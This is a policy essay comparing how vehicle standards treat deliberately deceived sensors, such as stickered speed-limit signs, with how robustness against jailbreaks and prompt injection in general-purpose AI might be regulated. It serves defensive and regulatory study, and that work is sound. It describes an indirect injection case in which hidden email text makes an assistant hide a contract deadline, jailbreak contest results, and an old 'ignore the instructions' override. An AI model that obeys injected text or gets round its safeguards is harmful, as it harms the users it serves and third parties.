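# What vehicle rules on deceived sensors can teach the regulation of robustness in general-purpose AI

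## Deliberate deception of cars and of general-purpose AI

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as its developer intends while someone is trying to make it fail. The subject developed around image recognition, where researchers found that a small designed change to a picture could change the label a computer gave it. It now covers two very different products: cars that read the road through cameras and other sensors, and general-purpose AI. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines general-purpose AI as models that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. The most capable of these models are usually called "frontier AI". People deliberately deceive both cars and general-purpose AI, for example by putting stickers on a road sign or by wording a request so that a chatbot explains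 what it should have refused to explain.

A regulator who wants cars or general-purpose AI to withstand deliberate deception has to write a requirement that specifies what the developer must show and how. Vehicle regulators have long experience writing requirements, and they have already had to decide where deceived sensors belong in their rules. This work has barely started for general-purpose AI. It is unclear how much of the vehicle experience carries over, since the two products have little in common except that attackers may try to deceive both.

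### From a camera image to a speed limit

A computer stores a camera image as a grid of numbers that record how much red, green and blue light fell on each point. A neural network does simple arithmetic on those numbers in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, such as "30", "50" or "100" for a speed-limit sign, and the software picks the answer with the highest score. A network that assigns labels to images in this way is called a classifier. Other systems in the car, such as a dashboard display or a speed warning, then use the answer.

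During training, a program runs thousands of labelled pictures through the network and adjusts its weights after each mistake, until it labels most of them correctly. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, trained one such classifier on 11,400 pictures of German speed-limit signs and reached 98% accuracy. But training only pushes the network towards the right label on pictures like those it was trained on, and does not make it rely on the features a person would look at. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, note that the behaviour of these systems depends on data, both in development and on the road, and expect no formal proof of safety for systems this complex at present. A manufacturer can collect evidence that its camera reads signs correctly, but cannot prove it the way an engineer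 proves that a beam will hold.

Why can a small change do so much? Every number in the image pushes each score slightly up or down. An attacker who works out the direction of each push can nudge all the numbers the helpful way at once. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out the usual approximation, which treats the score as a straight-line function close to the original image. If no number may change by more than ε, the score for the wrong answer then rises by roughly

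ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|),

where gᵢ is the sensitivity of the score to the i-th number. The smaller of the classifiers that Morgulis and colleagues trained took images of 32 by 32 points in three colours, so n was 3,072. Suppose each permitted nudge moves the score by a thousandth. Coordinated, the nudges move it by about 3, which may well overturn the right answer. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and moves the score by something like 0.06. It is the design that does the damage, and this is why a camera can cope with dirt and rain and still fail against a person.

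Researchers call the result an adversarial example. It is an input x + δ, with δ small, that the classifier answers differently from x, although a human viewer sees no reason for the difference. Besides sign reading, Yan and Yin list vehicle detection, lane marking, predicting other road users' paths and perception by lidar (laser ranging) as exposed tasks. "Perception attack" is the wider term for any deliberate change to the scene or to a sensor's signal that makes a vehicle misread its surroundings.

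### The first altered signs

Changes to a road sign that are too faint for people to see tend not to fool a classifier in real driving conditions. The camera may not register them, the angle and light keep changing, printers reproduce colours inaccurately, and an attacker cannot control the sign's background. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore used visible changes. They designed black and white stickers to look like ordinary graffiti and put them on a real stop sign. The target classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every image from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

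Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign result was narrower than its fame suggests. They had built the classifiers themselves and had full ("white-box") access to them, which they defended on the ground that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering. The classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene, using software called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeated it and added that self-driving cars more commonly use detectors than plain classifiers, but it also listed other attacks to which detectors were vulnerable. Eykholt and colleagues also reported extending their own method to a detector.

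Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the automotive supplier Harman, attacked a car system that was already on sale. They chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems of the time recognised only these. They didn't know how the car's software worked and could see only its final reading (a black-box attack), so they designed altered signs against their own classifier and relied on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool others. They printed the most promising signs at full size, stood them around a test track in the Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

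The 40% is a success rate for hand-picked attacks, so it does not show how often a random vandal would succeed. The team showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen to a stand-in classifier, kept roughly 100 of the best, and then chose by hand which to print. Some signs unexpectedly made the recognition unit freeze for about a minute, and the team counted these as successes for the attacker. It counted signs that the unit ignored as failures, though a missed sign may also matter to a driver. The experiment recorded what the unit reported, but did not test whether a car would have changed speed in response. It still showed that a manufacturer cannot rely on keeping its software secret to prevent such attacks. Researchers have since tested newer commercial cars, and the section "Describing the attacker a system must withstand" covers their results.

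### Safeguards, jailbreaks and injected instructions

A general-purpose model is also a neural network, but its input is mostly text. Its output is text or, if the developer connects it to tools, actions such as sending an email or running code. A model that takes such actions is called an agent. The abilities that make a model useful also make it open to misuse, because a model that can find a flaw in a program for the program's owner can also find it for an attacker.

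Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they use separate text classifiers to check requests and answers and block some of them. They also limit sensitive abilities to customers they have vetted, and monitor for misuse once the model is in service. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine them, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

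A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is typically the user, who controls the input directly (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests in a domain and is therefore far more useful to an attacker.

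Indirect prompt injection looks similar, and the press often gives it the same name, but it involves different parties. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a typical case has a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker hides instructions in the outside source and doesn't need direct access to the agent. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

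The trick works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) attributes the problem to this design, in which nothing enforces a separation between the two and the model resolves conflicts through learned behavior instead of a hard rule.

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often injection succeeds by running a public contest. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, since superseded, and some attempts succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on the best model to 8.5% on the worst. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But successes kept accumulating at a steady pace throughout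 the contest, and even a 0.5% success rate offers little reassurance when attackers can easily make many attempts.

### How cars and models reach the market

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs an authority's permission, called type approval, before it can sell a vehicle model. The system rests on a 1958 international agreement. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval* explains that, under this agreement, an approval the British authority issues for a UN regulation is valid in every other country that has signed up to that regulation. The regulations cover systems and components as well as cyber security (UN Regulation 155, discussed in "How vehicle rules divide accidents from attacks"). In June 2026 the responsible UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for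 driverless vehicles* (2026).

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be "stated in objective terms", according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. NHTSA then buys new cars from dealers, has independent laboratories test them, and investigates any apparent failure, which can end in a recall, according to its *OVSC Mission*. Equipment that no standard covers can still have a safety defect, and the manufacturer must then notify owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. The handbook's list of equipment under a standard includes tyres, brake hoses and child seats but no sign-reading camera. If a camera that stickers can fool came to NHTSA's attention at all, it would presumably be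 as a possible defect.

No single authority regulates general-purpose AI worldwide. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises these models directly under the AI Act, and can request technical documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so these powers do not amount to type approval. In that respect Europe treats AI models much as America treats cars. The new powers are already facing their first test, over incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face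 first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026).

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The section "Choosing between auditing the developer and testing the product" covers what they require developers to do.

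### Two cases and seven decisions

This section compares two cases of deliberate deception. In Case A, a driver-assistance camera reads a speed-limit sign that someone has altered, much as happened on the track in the Negev. In Case B, a user jailbreaks a general-purpose model to get help with a cyberattack.

The two cases differ in who attacks and who is harmed. In Case A, an outsider tampers with something the car reads, and the driver is innocent. The closest equivalent for AI models is indirect prompt injection. In Case B, the attacker is the customer, and the harm falls on a stranger. A rule that protects users from outside tampering does not necessarily protect other people from users, so Case B is the harder test of how useful vehicle rules are for regulating AI.

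Whoever writes a robustness requirement for either case has seven decisions to make:

1. Assign the problem, either as a safety hazard (a source of harm that nobody intends) or as a security threat (one that somebody does intend). This takes two sections, the first on cars and the second on jailbreaks.
2. Describe the attacker whom the system must withstand, including what that person knows and can spend.
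3. Rate the harm that a successful attack can do.
4. Limit the claim of robustness to stated conditions of use, since no developer can honestly promise more.
5. Choose between auditing the developer's processes and testing the product, or settle how much of each to demand.
6. Design the test, and fix the mark at which a system passes.
7. Keep the requirement in force after release, while attackers learn and the developer goes on changing the product.

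Each later section ends with the line it adds to a draft requirement for Case B.

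## How vehicle rules divide accidents from attacks

Six documents might apply to the question of who is responsible for the altered speed-limit sign in Case A. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, and the other five are voluntary. The documents sort causes of harm partly by whether anyone intended them, and the altered sign fits this scheme badly.

| Document | Subject | Does it own the altered sign? |
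|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | No, because nothing in the car is faulty |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | Systems that work as built but are not good enough | It owns the misreading, unless an attack caused it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Yes, if the engineers think of it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | It owns the network's weakness, but not the attack |
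| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Nearly, but Case A is not an autonomous product |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of vehicles for cyber security | Probably, through a catch-all clause |

### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, either because hardware fails at random or because someone made a mistake in the design. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list the dangerous things the vehicle could do and set a safety goal for each. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) points out that the older standard assumes the intended function is itself safe.

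The altered sign violates that assumption because the lens is clean, the processor is sound, and the network returns the answer that its weights produce. ISO concedes that one could call such a weakness a systematic fault, but still assigns the remedies to ISO 21448.

ISO 21448 was developed to address this gap. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for a second approach emerged while experts were revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, and a separate working group took it on. The standard covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides such shortcomings into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection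 on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of an object detector that misclassifies objects, which is very close to Case A.

Apart from its exclusions, ISO 21448 seems the natural standard for a misread sign. Its scope clause, which ISO publishes on the standard's catalogue page, excludes "cybersecurity threats". It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse.

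The introduction to ISO 21448 contains a table that matches each cause of a hazard to a standard, and the altered sign could fit three of its rows. Two of these rows, insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms and effects of the vehicle's surroundings, belong to ISO 21448. The table's examples of surroundings include weather and "passive infrastructure", which surely covers road signs. The third row, attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities", belongs to ISO/SAE 21434. Whether it applies depends on why the sign looks the way it does and on whether a weakness in a neural network counts as a security vulnerability.

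Snow, a teenager's graffiti or an attacker's carefully designed stickers might each make a car's camera read a 30 sign as 100. ISO 21448 covers the snow, and ISO/SAE 21434 is usually read as covering the stickers. The teenager acted deliberately but wasn't thinking about cars, and the table doesn't settle which standard covers that case. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like ordinary graffiti, so even an investigator examining the sign might not know which standard applied.

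Engineers apply this exclusion in practice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system. It follows a draft of ISO 21448, notes that SOTIF "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks" and leaves security out. This choice is legitimate and openly stated, but it means the safety case offers no assurance about a pedestrian whom someone has deliberately hidden from the detector. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), which sets out a method for evaluating automated driving on motorways through test scenarios, also excludes misuse and cybersecurity from its scope.

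### The cybersecurity standard

ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard to which ISO 21448 refers attacks. The catalogue entry for ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* describes its intended users as manufacturers and suppliers of electrical and electronic vehicle systems, and the teams responsible for safety, compliance and security. Its central method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list the assets worth protecting, describe how an attacker could compromise each one, and rate the damage and the feasibility of the attack. ("Describing the attacker a system must withstand" explains the feasibility ratings.)

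A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) can cover an altered sign, but someone has to think of that attack first. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis in which Ghosh and colleagues applied the method to vehicle perception and included attacks on traffic signs. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) notes that ISO/SAE 21434 covers how to manage security risk during development, and that specific attacks are outside its scope.

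What a security analysis covers depends heavily on the assets it lists. A team that lists software, cryptographic keys and data networks may never consider a sticker on a post, since the post belongs to the highway authority and nobody has broken into the car. Pavlitska and colleagues address this by listing the integrity of sensor data as an asset. An attacker who places a crafted object in front of the camera then compromises something the manufacturer has undertaken to protect.

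### Two documents written with AI in mind

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a "publicly available specification", which has less standing than a full ISO standard. According to its catalogue entry, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. A wrong speed limit from a neural network is an output insufficiency. Pavlitska and colleagues call the document the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars, and list redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on artificially varied data) among the measures it recommends.

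ISO/PAS 8800 still does not settle who is responsible for dealing with attacks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and places hazard and risk analysis outside its scope. Engineers are to do that analysis under the two older standards or under more specific ones. The older ones cover faults and insufficiencies, so the list of hazards may well reach the AI team without attacks on it. ISO's table of related publications lists five documents but not ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. A team could therefore do excellent work on robustness under ISO/PAS 8800 while addressing only non-malicious conditions such as fog, glare and worn paint.

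UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, comes closest to naming the problem. It requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously and, according to Pavlitska and colleagues, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities as a challenge of neural networks. In their comparison of nine standards, technical reports and laws, only UL 4600 covers all five weaknesses they examined: poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They found that ISO/SAE 21434 covers only robustness and that ISO 26262 covers none of the five.

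UL 4600 is the standard most explicit about adversarial inputs, but its title limits it to autonomous products. The sign-reading camera in Case A, like those already in ordinary cars, assists a human driver who remains in charge, so the standard was not written for it. A manufacturer could still borrow the standard's approach.

### Regulation 155 and its list of threats

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type and protect it against the risks they identify. ("Choosing between auditing the developer and testing the product" describes the approval procedure.) Part A of Annex 5 lists threats, and Part B lists mitigations for those that concern the vehicle itself. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the risks related to the threats in Part A, so it matters whether Part A includes deceiving a camera.

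The first obstacle is the definition of cyber security. In the UN Economic Commission for Europe's consolidated text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), it means that vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A narrow reading excludes a sticker on a sign, because the sticker touches no component of the car. A broader reading includes it, because the camera is an electronic component and the sticker exploits a weakness in it, causing a vehicle function to fail. The regulation's definition of a threat gives the broader reading some support. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, which does not require the attacker to touch the car, or even require an attacker.

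Item 4.1 in Part A, "spoofing of messages by impersonation", belongs to a wider entry on false "messages or data received by the vehicle". The drafters probably did not have road signs in mind, although the plain meaning of those words could include them. The entry is in a group about communication channels, and its examples are radio messages from other road users and signals from positioning satellites. As mitigation, Part B requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. A car can check a cryptographic signature on a radio message, but an ordinary metal sign has no signature, so this remedy cannot work on it.

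Item 16.3, "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", could cover all sensors or only wireless ones, such as a tyre-pressure sensor that reports by radio. The context suggests the narrower reading, which would exclude a camera. The surrounding entry concerns the manipulation of a vehicle's connectivity, and the matching mitigation is security controls for systems with remote access, which a sign-reading camera does not offer. Even if the item does cover cameras, "interference" better describes blinding one with a laser than what happens in Case A, where nobody disturbs the camera and it accurately records a false sign.

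The closest match to an altered road sign is UNECE's example under item 32.1, the manipulation of "the information collected by a sensor". In the example, someone holds a magnet against a gearbox sensor. The sensor works correctly and measures a real magnetic field, but the field misrepresents the state of the gearbox. An altered sign deceives a camera in the same way. The example also shows that the drafters did not restrict cyber threats to software and networks. But the remedy does not fit altered signs, because the measures in Part B for item 32.1 are meant to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Someone has to reach into the vehicle to use the magnet, but can put stickers on a roadside sign without touching the vehicle.

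Part B suggests that correlating data from different sources could mitigate attacks on sensor data. This might work on Case A, where a car could compare the camera's reading with the speed limit stored in its map. But the advice appears beside item 20.3, which is about people who tamper with monitoring systems, so an engineer looking for advice on cameras would have little reason to look there.

If Regulation 155 covers altered signs, it does so through a catch-all. The manufacturer must consider the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk", and must find another appropriate mitigation where the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. After the published demonstrations on real cars, it would be hard to argue that altered signs are irrelevant, so the better view is that the regulation covers them. But the manufacturer makes the first judgement about relevance, and an assessor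 who works through the list will find no entry that would lead them to ask about road signs.

### The 2023 amendment on spoofing

The UN forum for vehicle regulations amended item 4.1 in 2023, and the change shows how much the choice of examples can matter. The old examples were satellite-positioning messages and "802.11p V2X during platooning". V2X is radio communication between a vehicle and its surroundings, 802.11p is one technical standard for it, and platooning means driving in a close convoy. A UN working group proposed new wording in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a record of the proposal on a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, gives two reasons: the name of the radio standard was out of date, and platooning was a niche use.

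The new text refers to cooperative awareness messages, which vehicles use to tell each other they are present, and to messages that coordinate manoeuvres. According to GlobalAutoRegs, all 35 parties present voted for the amendment in June 2023, and it took effect on 5 January 2024. The amendment updated the examples of spoofed radio messages but did not change how the rules treat cameras and signs.

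Satellite positioning also stayed in the text after a sharper dispute. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, asked for a clarification in July 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), and its expert raised the subject again in January 2023. The prescribed mitigation was to verify messages, so SAE feared that authorities would demand cryptographic authentication of satellite signals, which manufacturers had not yet widely deployed. The British expert replied that the regulation mandated no technology. GlobalAutoRegs reports from the minutes that the SAE expert agreed about the text but said that an example may become a requirement in practice, and that this had already happened to one supplier.

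One supplier's experience is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Assessors need something to check and suppliers need something to put in contracts, so both will turn to the listed examples. If listing a technique can create demand for it even when it is not ready, leaving out altered signs probably means fewer people ask about them.

### Why engineers separated the two

The division makes sense because faults, insufficiencies and attacks cause harm in different ways, and engineers need different evidence to show they have dealt with each. Hardware fails at random, so an engineer can estimate how often a part will fail and add a backup. For insufficiencies, ISO 21448 has engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, track tests and long-term driving, then improve the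 system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. This works because a scenario that has not appeared in thousands of hours of driving is probably rare.

The rarity of a scenario offers no protection against someone who can create it on purpose. Suppose that dirt and shadow happen to form a pattern that the camera misreads on one sign in ten million. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each passing 100 signs a day, would meet such a sign about once in ten days. An attacker who puts the same pattern on one sign that every car passes daily will cause 10,000 misreadings a day. With the same camera, these misreadings become 100,000 times as frequent, and no one could have predicted the increase from any amount of ordinary driving.

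Security specialists begin with what an attacker might want and be able to do, and they expect this to change, whereas a safety engineer can reasonably treat the physics of braking as settled. Because any list of known attacks soon becomes incomplete, Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for new attacks on cars already on the road and to keep data that help to analyse them.

Separate standards let each profession use methods that suit its subject. They also spare safety engineers from inventing a probability for malice, which would probably mean little. The separation also makes it possible to finish a safety argument, because an engineer can test a camera in many weather conditions but not against every future attacker. The problem is the assumption that the cause of each hazard will already be known when the hazard appears.

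### How the sign falls between two teams

Imagine that a test engineer at a manufacturer reports the altered-sign problem. The SOTIF team finds that someone altered the sign deliberately, so it follows the scope clause of ISO 21448 and passes the report to security. The security team finds no intrusion, malicious message or open port. It concludes that the camera is not good enough at reading signs, which is a performance problem, and sends the report back. Both teams have applied their own rules sensibly. The AI team could help, but under ISO/PAS 8800 it waits for someone else to identify the hazard.

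Outsiders cannot count how many risk assessments mention altered signs, because manufacturers give the assessments to the approval authority and Regulation 155 requires confidential treatment of their protected know-how. Some companies do study the problem, since Morgulis and colleagues did their track tests at an automotive supplier, but the documents leave it to each company's initiative. Yan and Yin observe that researchers also usually treat work on adversarial examples as cybersecurity, although malicious traffic signs are part of the environment in which a self-driving car has to operate and so matter for SOTIF too.

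UN regulators seem to have foreseen part of the difficulty. Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to employ people with both cyber security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, the first version of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of that knowledge. An assessor who knows all three could notice a hazard that nobody has taken responsibility for, but only after the manufacturer has finished designing the car.

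### Attempts to join the two analyses

One remedy is to include attacks in the safety process. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* applies SOTIF's improvement cycle to compromised sensors instead of bad weather. Engineers start from the system's specification, look for hazardous scenarios in which one or more sensors give false data, and change the design until it handles them safely. They aim to learn which functions fail and which stay safe when a given sensor is wrong, and to set sensor requirements while the design can still change. The method doesn't require agreement about motive, since the car must stay safe after a false reading whoever caused it. It is less useful for deciding which attacks are likely enough to justify spending on defences.

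Yan and Yin go further and propose using adversarial examples as routine SOTIF test cases. They suggest that some of these images can stand in for bad weather and sensor failures, so that an outside threat becomes a tool for improving the system. The idea is attractive because it gives the safety team its own reason to work on attacks. However, a camera that passes such tests copes with those particular images, and an attacker can design others. Yan and Yin say that researchers have neglected this area.

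A French project, PRISSMA, tried a common inventory. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, models a complete automated transport system, from the vehicle to the traffic control centre. It then lists the data and functions that need protection, including sensor data, and collects the known threats to each part. It has separate chapters on attacks against outward-facing sensors and against machine learning, and it reproduces the Annex 5 list. An inventory like this makes it harder to overlook the altered sign, but someone must still decide who will deal with it.

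The fullest attempt is the joint workflow that Pavlitska and colleagues published in April 2026. They ran a safety analysis (HARA) and a security analysis (TARA) side by side on one system, a neural network that interprets camera images for a car that can drive itself at least part of the time. Both analyses start from the same description of the system. The HARA examines how each weakness of the network could produce a dangerous malfunction, and the TARA examines how an attacker could exploit it. Each analysis rates its risks by its own method, and the workflow ends with safety goals from the HARA and decisions about risk treatment from the TARA.

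The safety and security analyses both covered crafted inputs. The safety analysis identified a hazard in which such an input causes a misclassification and then a crash, and it set a goal of robustness against adversarial manipulation. The security analysis identified an attack in which a sticker makes the network classify a road as empty when there is a vehicle on it, and it rated the risk as high. Other weaknesses also appeared in both analyses. For example, a network that is too slow may make the car brake too late on a busy street, and an attacker could slow it down on purpose with flickering lights.

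The safety and security analyses sometimes gave the same problem different priority, which is the best argument for doing both. For example, a network may report physically impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. Pavlitska and colleagues found this fairly unimportant for safety but more serious for security, because an attacker could provoke such errors without triggering the usual safety responses. A company that ran only the safety analysis would have given the problem low priority.

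The ratings deserve little weight. The three authors acknowledge that they assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. They also considered only cameras on self-driving cars, whereas Case A has a driver who may notice the error. The exercise does show that one team can do both analyses from a single description of the system, and that the altered sign is then hard to overlook. It produces two sets of goals but does not settle who must act on them.

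ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision, so the committee could specify what should happen when an attack exploits an insufficiency. It could do this while keeping the division between accidents and attacks. A sentence making one team responsible for the misread sign until another team accepts responsibility in writing would close most of the gap.

### What a rule writer can take from this

The vehicle standards assign work by cause, but whoever discovers a malfunction sees the effect first and may never learn the cause. If people can cause a malfunction on purpose, it is safer to make someone responsible for it whatever its cause. That person can then call on safety engineers, security engineers and AI specialists as needed, and cannot close the case by showing that it falls under another standard. A list of examples should include at least one attack in which nobody breaks into anything,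 since both the narrow definition and the access-control remedies of Regulation 155 make such attacks easy to miss.

Case B needs such an owner too, because a user who jailbreaks a model also breaks into nothing. The first line of the draft requirement is therefore:

> *For every malfunction that a person could cause deliberately, with or without unauthorised access to any system, the developer shall name one owner, who remains responsible until another named owner accepts the malfunction in writing.*

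## Deciding whether a jailbreak is a safety hazard or a security threat

The rule that every deliberate malfunction needs a named owner does not settle who should own Case B, where a user jailbreaks a model to get help with a cyberattack. A large developer typically has one team that trains models to refuse harmful requests and another that protects the company's systems from intruders, and either could plausibly own the problem. Some researchers treat jailbreaks as security threats because an adversary causes them. Others treat them as safety failures because the model's own output harms people outside the company. Still others want developers to manage safety and security together.

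### Jailbreaks as security threats

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two terms by intent, much as the vehicle standards do. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and so to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. A chatbot has a safety problem if it gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training, and a security problem if an attacker tricks it into bypassing its filters and writing malicious code. The paper classes both jailbreaks and spoofed vehicle sensors as security problems.

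An example from message transmission shows the difference between a safety hazard and a security threat. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, S = CRC(m), which is a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives. If his number differs from S, noise has corrupted the message or the checksum. The checksum is useless against an attacker, Eve, who can replace the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's tampering, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which also depends on a secret key k that only she and Bob know.

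Training a model to refuse harmful requests works rather like the checksum. It deals well with people who ask for something harmful in plain words, but much less well with someone who studies the refusals and rewords the request until one gets through. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks the defender has never seen and has had no time to prepare for. Its main argument is that attacking is easier than defending. A blogger or another language model can write a jailbreak, whereas a defence takes substantial effort and may not stop the next attack. The paper cites a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences generally ineffective. It also notes that for 22 months, until July 2024, users could override developers' instructions to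 OpenAI's models just by telling the model to ignore them.

Those examples are old, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks in AI agents, finds that modern models have a strong built-in baseline of safety. But whatever the particular jailbreak, a developer that patches them one at a time will stay behind as long as attacks take fewer resources than defences. Security engineers have more experience of that situation than anyone else.

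Intent is still an awkward basis for assigning work. In Lin and colleagues' table of applications, keeping a chatbot from generating inherently harmful instructions counts as safety, and stopping attackers who jailbreak it counts as security. So when a model writes malicious code, the failure is the safety team's if the user simply asked and the security team's if the user had to trick the model first, even though the code does the same damage. A developer also cannot read motives from text. People try to break chatbots out of curiosity or for amusement too, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Their inputs may look just like an attacker's.

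### Jailbreaks as safety failures

If the terms are defined by what needs protection, the answer changes, and Case B is a safety failure whatever caused it. According to Qi and colleagues, safety traditionally means preventing harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. In Case B the attacker steals nothing from the developer, and the model goes on working normally for everyone else. The damage falls on the owners of the computers under attack.

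The *International AI Safety Report* uses safety in this broad sense. Lin and colleagues note, with some disapproval, that its definition of safety includes preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes", while it reserves security for technical interference such as cyberattacks on the model or leaks of its source code. McDermid, Jia and Habli, who come from conventional safety engineering, also count harmful content such as bomb-making instructions as a safety matter in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They place this under "upstream" safety, the safety of a general model before anyone has built it into a particular product. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, which engineers assess in context, for example for a car on certain roads at certain speeds.

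The best argument for treating a jailbreak as a safety hazard is that the developer chose to build the ability the attacker wants into a product offered to the public. It is therefore fair to ask whether the model should have that ability at all, who should have access to it, and how much damage it could do. A team whose job is to prevent jailbreaks may never raise those questions.

Safety engineers also have useful methods. McDermid and colleagues ask whether common mode failure, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time, could help to assess safeguards. Suppose a developer stacks three safeguards, each of which misses one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, one harmful request in a million gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests, one in 100 gets through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. This could realistically happen when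 the safeguards are themselves language models with similar training.

Vehicle standards are an uncomfortable precedent for classifying jailbreaks. McDermid and colleagues observe that upstream safety work is mostly about whether a system is safe when it functions as intended, which for cars is the subject of ISO 21448. But that standard excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, and Case B is arguably both. An AI safety team that copied the standard's scope would not be responsible for misuse, even though misuse is a large part of what such teams currently work on.

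### Managing the two together

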